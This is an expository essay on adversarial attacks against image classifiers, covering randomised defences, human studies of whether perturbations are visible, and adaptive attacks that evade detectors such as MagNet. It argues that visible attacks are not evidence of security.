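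| Trained without noise | Baseline | Effect of noise in use alone |
| Trained with noise | Effect of noise in training alone | Combined effect |

The lower-left case is especially useful because the network is deterministic and ordinary attacks work on it. If it scores as well as the combined version, adding noise in use has no measurable benefit. If it scores much worse, noise in use may be helping, or the attack on the random version may be too weak. Running that attack with more draws and more steps can distinguish these explanations. Stalder and colleagues left this case out of their small-network experiment, so their table doesn't show how much of the 12.0% under EoT comes from training on noise.

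A separate control is to switch off the noise while building the attack. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) describes three attacks on each randomised defence: one on the unmodified model, one using EoT over ten random draws, and one on a copy without the randomness. If images from the third attack fool the randomised model more often than those from the other two, the noise was mainly obstructing the attack.

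Noise can lower accuracy on clean images, and a paper that reports only accuracy under attack leaves this out. In the small-network experiment, noise lowered clean accuracy from 74.5% to 68.5%. To separate successful attacks from chance errors, *Stochastic Security* (2020) recommends averaging the model's outputs over many draws, for both clean and attacked images, and counting an attack as successful only if the averaged prediction is wrong. The 10 to 30 draws that attackers typically use for EoT can be too few for this, because a borderline image may still be misclassified by chance.

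## Why visible attacks are not accepted as evidence of security

An attack can fool a network and still fail if someone notices it. The 2017 paper on the noise and bounded ReLU defence relied on this idea when it claimed that the defence made attacks visible. Security researchers generally don't accept such a claim as evidence of robustness. How visible an attack is depends on the attacker's method and on how people view the image, and many classifiers run without anyone looking at their inputs. A defender can count on people to catch attacks only if the system includes human reviewers and someone has tested how well they detect attacks.

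### The case for visibility

Zantedeschi and colleagues describe an attacker as someone who wants a reward without raising suspicion. They argue that accuracy under attack is misleading on its own, because it counts every wrong answer as a success for the attacker, even when the altered image could never pass for a real one. They call such an attack "arguably not effective". If an attacker smears a handwritten 7 until it is meaningless, the image no longer has a correct label.

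*On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) gives the example of a person who wears a disguise at an airport. If the staff recognise the disguise as an attempt to trick the system, they can detain the person, so the system's mistake does little harm.

*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) applies the same reasoning to the usual budget of 8/255. Most viewers in its survey noticed changes of that size, so the paper suggests that such changes are too obvious to count as truly successful attacks. If a model works alongside human operators, even untrained operators could usually see why it had failed. Smaller changes are more dangerous because the operators would have no explanation for the error.

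A defence that forces attackers to make larger changes is useful because it rules out all the smaller changes that used to work. If the remaining changes are large enough for people to notice reliably, an attacker who has to get past a human reviewer will struggle.

### Two verdicts based on example images

The caption to a figure of ten MNIST digits in the 2017 paper claims that with the defence "the attack becomes visually detectable". The figure shows the smallest changes that standard attacks needed to fool each network. Elsewhere, the paper calls the adversarial examples only "potentially" detectable.

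Carlini and Wagner deny the claim, writing that adversarial examples for the defended network "are not more visually detectable" than those for an undefended one. They support this with the mean distortions from their re-test and a figure that shows each original image beside an attack on the network with only bounded ReLU and an attack on the full defence. The figure doesn't include an attack on an undefended network, but the bounded ReLU network is a fair substitute because bounded ReLU alone had changed the distortion very little. Neither group tested whether people could pick out the altered images.

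The re-test's 100% success rate alone doesn't refute the 2017 claim, because the designers had not claimed that attacks would fail. Carlini and colleagues later advised that researchers who attack a defence should stay within its stated threat model. By that rule, refuting the claim requires altered images that fool the network without people noticing the changes. But the 2017 paper didn't specify who would view the images, for how long, or whether they could compare them with the originals, so the claim was hard to test.

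The paper describes $\sigma$, the strength of the training noise, as roughly the size of an acceptable change that nobody would perceive. On MNIST, $\sigma$ was 0.3. Carlini and Wagner's attack on the defended network changed pixels by about 0.09 on average (as a root mean square), well below that standard. The standard is doubtful, since noise of 0.3 is obvious on a plain black background. Changes of 0.09 may well be visible there too, but so may the changes of about 0.07 that fooled the undefended network.

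### What viewers notice at the same budget

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people notice adversarial changes, using viewers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each viewer saw a photograph for one second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and a second photograph for one second, then judged whether the two photographs were the same. The adversarial pairs showed an original and an adversarial example in random order. The study collected about 14,000 judgements on 2,800 pairs, covering seven kinds of attack. At L-infinity budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, viewers called 7%, 11% and 39% of the adversarial pairs different. They also called 4.1% of identical pairs different, so they barely noticed the smallest changes.

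In the 2025 survey in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, 330 participants judged photographs of birds one at a time, after seeing one example altered at 8/255 and another at 1/255. They did poorly on the smallest changes but identified most images altered at 4/255 and over 80% of those altered at 8/255.

Two smaller studies also used a budget of 8/255. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) concerns noise that people can add to photos of themselves to stop others from training an image generator on them. Its 26 volunteers saw each face beside its altered version and picked the altered one 60.8% of the time. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) presents M-Attack-V2, an attack on models that process both images and text. Ten groups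 of viewers each sorted 25 altered and 25 unaltered images. They identified 27.4% of the altered ones, and 42% at twice the budget.

| Images | What viewers did | Altered images identified at 8/255 |
|---|---|---:|
| Photographs in 100 classes | Compared each with its original, one second each | 39% |
| Birds | Judged single images after seeing examples | over 80% |
| Faces | Compared each with its original, side by side | 61% |
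| Images altered by M-Attack-V2 | Judged single images | 27% |

Together, the studies show that perturbations with the same budget, such as 8/255, are not always equally visible, but the studies differ in too many ways to tell which difference matters most. Even viewers who could compare the image with the original did not consistently do better than those who judged single images.

The detection rate also depends on how willing viewers are to call an image altered. In the bird survey, each set of 50 images contained 40 altered ones, so a participant who answered "altered" every time would have had a detection rate of 100% at every budget. Every pair in the face study included an altered image, so the study has no false-alarm rate. In the M-Attack-V2 study, viewers missed more attacks and also raised more false alarms on unaltered images when the budget was smaller.

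False alarms matter because attacks are usually rare. Let $\pi$ be the share of images that an attacker has altered, $h$ the share of those that a reviewer flags, and $f$ the share of ordinary images that the reviewer flags by mistake. The share of flagged images that are really attacks is

$$\frac{\pi h}{\pi h + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Suppose one image in 10,000 is an attack, and a reviewer performs as well as the viewers in Laidlaw and colleagues' study did at 8/255, flagging 39% of attacks ($h = 0.39$) and 4.1% of harmless images ($f = 0.041$). Only about one flagged image in a thousand would then be an attack. The real false-alarm rate could be higher, because Laidlaw and colleagues measured it on pairs of identical photographs. A reviewer would also see photographs with heavy compression, poor lighting or ordinary camera noise, and none of these four studies included harmless images like these.

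The L2 results of Laidlaw and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much more visible the 2017 defence could have made attacks on CIFAR-10. They tested three L2 budgets, each double the last, and viewers noticed 8%, 12% and 51% of the changes. If the photographs had the usual 224 × 224 pixels, the middle budget amounts to an average change of about 3.1 levels on the scale from 0 to 255. Fooling the defended CIFAR-10 network in the re-test took roughly the same average change, compared with 2.6 for the undefended one. Interpolating between the lower two budgets suggests that the defence would raise the detection rate by about one percentage point. The true figure could easily be several times larger or smaller, because CIFAR-10 images are much smaller than these photographs and the pattern of the noise may differ. Still, there is little reason to expect that the defence made an invisible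 attack visible.

### Changes that alter what people see

Some studies measured whether people misread altered images, which is different from noticing that an image looks odd. Sharif and colleagues recruited 399 people in the United States and asked each to label 25 images, choosing from ten classes. Some participants saw unaltered images, others saw ordinary adversarial examples, and the rest saw images altered to mislead both people and the network. No participant saw two versions of the same image. If the groups label an original and its altered version differently, the two don't look alike.

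In the MNIST part of the study, Sharif and colleagues limited how many pixels they could change (the L0 norm), but not how much each one changed. Changing about 4% of the pixels, or roughly 31 of 784, reduced people's accuracy to 3%. A small L0 distance therefore doesn't guarantee that an image still looks the same.

A large distance doesn't guarantee a visible attack either. Sharif and colleagues discuss earlier attacks that only rotated and shifted CIFAR-10 images. The results still look like ordinary pictures of a dog or a horse, but at least one value changes by 0.87 or more, and the L2 distance is at least 15.83, over 30 times the usual budget. Modern Descartes' 2018 essay *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* cites an experiment in which picking the worst of ten random rotations and shifts reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy by 72%. A defence can increase the pixel noise an attacker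 needs without protecting against these transformations.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report that their best CIFAR-10 model, a very robust network, kept 74% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. They showed people the images that had fooled it in a small study, and estimated that human accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be about 90%. The remaining 10% were images that no longer fitted their original labels. Since the model failed on 26% of the test set, people apparently misread around four in ten of the images that fooled it.

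This result complicates the argument that visible attacks are evidence of security. An attack on an undefended network usually leaves a noisy picture of the original object, but an attack on a robust network may have to make the picture look like something else. Such an attack changes what people see, yet a reviewer shown a plausible deer has no reason to suspect that the picture originally showed a horse. Some of the errors at 8/255 are also unfairly counted against the model, because that budget allows attacks to change the image's true class. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that attacks should have to produce images that still fit their labels.

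### Attackers can choose how visible to be

A less visible adversarial example may exist even when an attack finds a visible one, because most attacks on image classifiers only limit or minimise a norm of the change and don't try to hide it. Sen and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, compared several pixel norms and other distance measures with people's judgements of when a difference becomes just noticeable. None of the measures matched those judgements. The pixel 3-norm, which adds up the cubes of the changes, came closest, but how well it matched varied considerably.

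Attacks with the same budget can differ greatly in how visible they are. In a second test of M-Attack-V2, ten participants looked at 40 altered images, ten from each of four attacks, all with a budget of 16/255. The researchers told them that half the images were altered and asked them to pick the 20 that seemed most altered. Participants picked 84% of the images from the most obvious attack and about 30% from each of the two least obvious. Because everyone had to pick exactly half the images, these figures rank the attacks by visibility but aren't detection rates.

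*IAP* (2025) describes an attack that changes only a patch of the image and chooses the patch's position and content so that people are unlikely to notice it. In its study, 28 participants with a background in machine learning each saw 20 pairs of clean and attacked images. They identified the attacked image in 94.5% of pairs from MPGD, another patch attack, but in only 4.2% of pairs from IAP. An evaluator who tested visibility with MPGD alone could have concluded that patches are easy to spot.

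Attackers can also change an image's colours or textures instead of adding fine noise. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) does this, often with changes far larger than the usual norm budgets allow. In its study, 598 online workers saw pairs of real and altered images for three seconds and picked the one that looked real. They chose the altered image 47.6% of the time for colour changes and 43.3% for texture changes. If they couldn't tell the difference, they would choose it 50% of the time.

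Laidlaw and colleagues designed attacks around a closer approximation of human vision, called LPIPS. It passes two images through a neural network and measures how much the network's internal signals differ. Across the attacks in their study, LPIPS had a correlation of 0.94 with how often viewers noticed the change. One of their attacks, which raises the model's loss while penalising LPIPS distances above a limit, was both less visible and more successful than the standard L-infinity attack at 8/255:

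| Attack | Viewers noticed | Attack succeeded |
|---|---:|---:|
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 39% | 55.7% |
| LPIPS limit of 0.5 | 27% | 98.4% |

Each success rate is for a classifier trained to resist that kind of attack, so the two rates come from different networks. Even so, a defence that makes L-infinity attacks require visible changes would clearly not ensure that people notice attacks.

LPIPS costs much less than human viewers, but it can't replace them altogether, because a metric that correlates well with human judgement on average can still be unreliable against an attacker who knows that it is in use. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) looks for tiny changes that reverse such a metric's ranking of which of two images is closer to a third, and reports that the rankings often change although people's opinions stay the same.

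### An experiment that could test the 2017 claim

Testing whether a defence makes attacks more visible requires comparing the defended network with an undefended one. This takes at least four versions of each picture: the original, the least visible successful attack on each network, and a copy with harmless random noise of the same size as the attack on the defended network. The noisy copy is included to test whether viewers can tell an attack from an ordinary noisy picture. The evaluator should run several strong attacks on each network, including one designed to reduce visibility.

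Each viewer should see only one version of any picture. Whether the original appears beside it depends on the system the experiment is meant to represent. A content moderator normally has nothing to compare an upload with, so an experiment on moderation should leave the original out. Most of the images should be unaltered, because people who expect every second image to be an attack are probably more alert than people who see one a month.

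In *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for such studies, each participant rates 106 real and adversarial images on a five-point scale from "definitely modified" to "definitely real". This scale is useful because it records how sure people are, which a yes-or-no question does not. The framework also includes attention checks, and participants learn in advance what happens if they fail them.

The evaluator needs a separate question to find out whether people can still recognise the object. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) uses one button for each of the ten classes and another for "Cannot tell". Without the last option, viewers who had no idea would get about 10% right by guessing. The study also enlarges every MNIST and CIFAR-10 image to 256 × 256 pixels without smoothing, so all participants see the same blocks of colour.

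A test needs about 385 independent judgements for each network to have an 80% chance of finding a rise in the detection rate from 40% to 50%, at the usual 5% significance level. Judgements by the same person or about the same picture tend to agree, so the real number is higher. If the true rise were only one point, as the rough estimate for CIFAR-10 suggests, the study would need tens of thousands of judgements, and the improvement would hardly be worth measuring.

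### What attackers need to hide

Even a well-measured gain in visibility matters only if someone sees the image and cares. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone by fooling its face recognition can hold up any picture, however strange, because nobody else is watching. Gilmer and colleagues (2018) use this situation, among others, in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* to classify attackers by what they have to preserve. They argue that researchers who study a set of rules for security reasons should give at least one sufficiently motivating example of where those rules apply.

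Modern Descartes summarises their categories. Someone who uploads a pirated film has to get past an automatic matching system, but can crop the film, rotate it or add boxes as long as it remains watchable, and the audience doesn't want to report it. A spammer can write "V14Gr4" as long as customers understand the word, and malware only has to keep working. The argument that visibility matters is strongest for someone who wants to evade face recognition at an airport, because they also have to avoid alarming the security staff.

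In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a realistic case in which an attacker needed a changed input that people couldn't distinguish from the original, and were "unable to find a compelling example". They concede that a less noticeable change often helps the attacker, since it may be easier to deny or may work for longer before anyone detects it. Visibility can therefore put an attacker at a disadvantage without preventing the attack.

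People may notice a change without recognising it as an attack. Researchers have made classifiers misread stop signs by putting stickers on them, and a passer-by would probably take the stickers for vandalism. Modern Descartes points out that an attacker could also hang a fake branch in front of the sign, or put mud on a licence plate. Both are visible, but neither looks like an attempt to fool a computer. Similarly, a moderator may see noise in a photograph and blame a cheap camera.

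Some real attackers also use changes that people can see. *Stealthy Porn* (Yuan et al., 2019) examines sexual images that criminals use for illicit advertising and alter to get past explicit-content filters. The study found more than 4,000 such images among about four million from social media. People could clearly see the noise and distortion, but the images still worked as advertisements because they kept their sexual appeal. *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (Apruzzese et al., 2023) draws on three case studies from practice to argue that actual attackers tend to use simple tactics against machine-learning systems instead of the optimised attacks in research papers.

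This evidence is biased because researchers are more likely to find attacks that people can see, so we can't use it to estimate how common invisible attacks are. But it does show that visible attacks can succeed against working systems, which is enough to reject the general rule that an attack has failed if people can see it.

Carlini and colleagues argue that defenders should test against small changes, even if real attackers rarely need to keep their changes small, because a network that fails against small changes will almost certainly also fail against attackers with more freedom. Resistance to small changes is therefore a minimum requirement, and meeting it doesn't establish that a system is secure in practice.

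### Detectors in place of people

A defender who can't afford human reviewers might use a program to spot the larger changes. Zantedeschi and colleagues suggest that the distance to the nearest training image, one of their robustness scores, could also be used to detect them. They didn't test it as a detector, which would have required setting a threshold, measuring the false-alarm rate and trying attacks designed to stay below the threshold.

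Carlini and Wagner's attack on MagNet illustrates the last requirement. MagNet's detectors reject an image when some score $D_j(x')$ exceeds a threshold $\tau_j$. One such score is the difference between the image and its reconstruction by an auto-encoder. The attackers added a term to their objective,

$$\sum_j \max\big(D_j(x') - \tau_j,\; 0\big),$$

which is zero when every detector accepts the image and grows as the scores exceed their thresholds. The search therefore looks for an image that fools the classifier and passes the detectors at once. Because they were working with their own copies of the detectors, they left a safety margin. They set their thresholds to reject 1% of normal images, whereas the real defence rejected only 0.1%.

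Evading the whole defence, including the detectors, increased the mean L2 distortion by 37% on MNIST (from 1.64 to 2.25) and by 50% on CIFAR-10 (from 0.30 to 0.45), but the attack still succeeded on at least 99% of images. The same approach defeated the noise-based detector that Tramèr and colleagues examined in 2020. High detection rates on standard attacks are therefore weak evidence of security unless the attacks also targeted the detector. This applies to the detection rates sometimes cited as a reason to regard 8/255 as an unrealistic perturbation budget.

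### Perturbations that look meaningful

A related argument is that meaningful changes in attacked images can be evidence of a defence's robustness. Suppose an attack starts from a blank image and changes it without limit until the network classifies it as a cat. The result usually looks like noise for an ordinary network, but has recognisable cat features for many robust networks. Attacks on "Ensemble everything everywhere" also produced such features, which Zhang and colleagues describe as perhaps the most convincing reason to expect that defence to work.

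The defence kept only about 11% accuracy on CIFAR-10 once Zhang and colleagues had adapted their attack, even though the features had seemed to rule out gradient masking. The features had also suggested that the network relied on what people rely on, instead of on patterns they can't see. ME-Net, an earlier defence that reconstructs images by matrix estimation, also produced interpretable perturbations, but adaptive attacks showed that its robustness was low.

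Meaningful perturbations can appear even when gradients are masked, because the tests for the two cover different distances. An attack with no limit on its changes can probably follow the overall slope of the loss across small bumps. An attack limited to 8/255 has to find an adversarial example close to the original image, where the same bumps can trap it. The success of an unlimited attack therefore doesn't show that the search works within 8/255.

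The argument also reverses a conditional. Many robust models have interpretable perturbations, but that doesn't mean that most models with interpretable perturbations are robust. Bayes' rule shows how far such an observation should change someone's mind:

$$\frac{P(\text{robust}\mid\text{interpretable})}{P(\text{not robust}\mid\text{interpretable})} = \frac{P(\text{interpretable}\mid\text{robust})}{P(\text{interpretable}\mid\text{not robust})}\cdot\frac{P(\text{robust})}{P(\text{not robust})}.$$

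Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of robust defences and 30% of the others have interpretable perturbations. Finding such perturbations then triples the odds that a defence is robust. If one in ten new defences is robust, the probability rises from 10% to 25%, which justifies examining the defence further but not trusting it.

The perturbations also varied from image to image. In the adversarial examples that Zhang and colleagues' attack found within the budget, some changes clearly resembled the new class, as when a cat became a dog, while others had no apparent meaning. A few selected pictures could have made the changes look either meaningful or meaningless, much as they did in the dispute over the 2017 defence.

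### When visibility does count

Visibility is relevant when a person reviews images before the system acts on them. The review is then part of the defence, and the threat model should describe it: which images people see, for how long, whether they have anything to compare them with, and what happens when they flag one. Suppose an attack fools the classifier on a share $a$ of images, a reviewer sees a random share $q$ of all images, and flags a share $h$ of the attacked ones. The share of attacks that succeed unnoticed is

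$$a\,(1 - q h).$$

If the attack always fools the classifier and reviewers catch 80% of the attacked images they see, reviewing every image reduces the attacker's success rate to 20%, but reviewing one image in twenty only reduces it to 96%. A high detection rate in a laboratory study is therefore weak evidence about the security of a system that sends only a small sample of its images to reviewers.

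The attacker can also adapt to human review by making smaller changes that people are less likely to flag. The 2025 bird study shows that how well this works depends on the model's robustness. Its undefended ResNet-50 classified 73.7% of untouched images correctly but only 0.15% at a budget of 1/255, where people did poorly at spotting changes. Human review would hardly help that network, because an attacker could fool it without being noticed. With standard adversarial training, accuracy was much lower on untouched images, at 34.6%, but fell only to 27.8% at 1/255. At that budget, an attacker could overturn about a fifth of the network's correct answers. Overturning most of the rest would require changes that people often notice.

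A defence can therefore stop small changes while a human reviewer catches large ones. This works only if the defence stays accurate for all changes too small for reviewers to catch reliably. Noise augmentation with bounded ReLU raised the average distortion by 20% on CIFAR-10, which is unlikely to be enough.

Designers who want to count the visibility of attacks as part of their defence should make a claim about the whole system. They might claim that at most 5% of attacked uploads get past both the classifier and the reviewers, and that the reviewers wrongly flag at most 1% of ordinary uploads. An evaluator can test this by giving attackers full knowledge of the classifier and the review procedure, mixing the attacked images into normal traffic, and counting how many get through.
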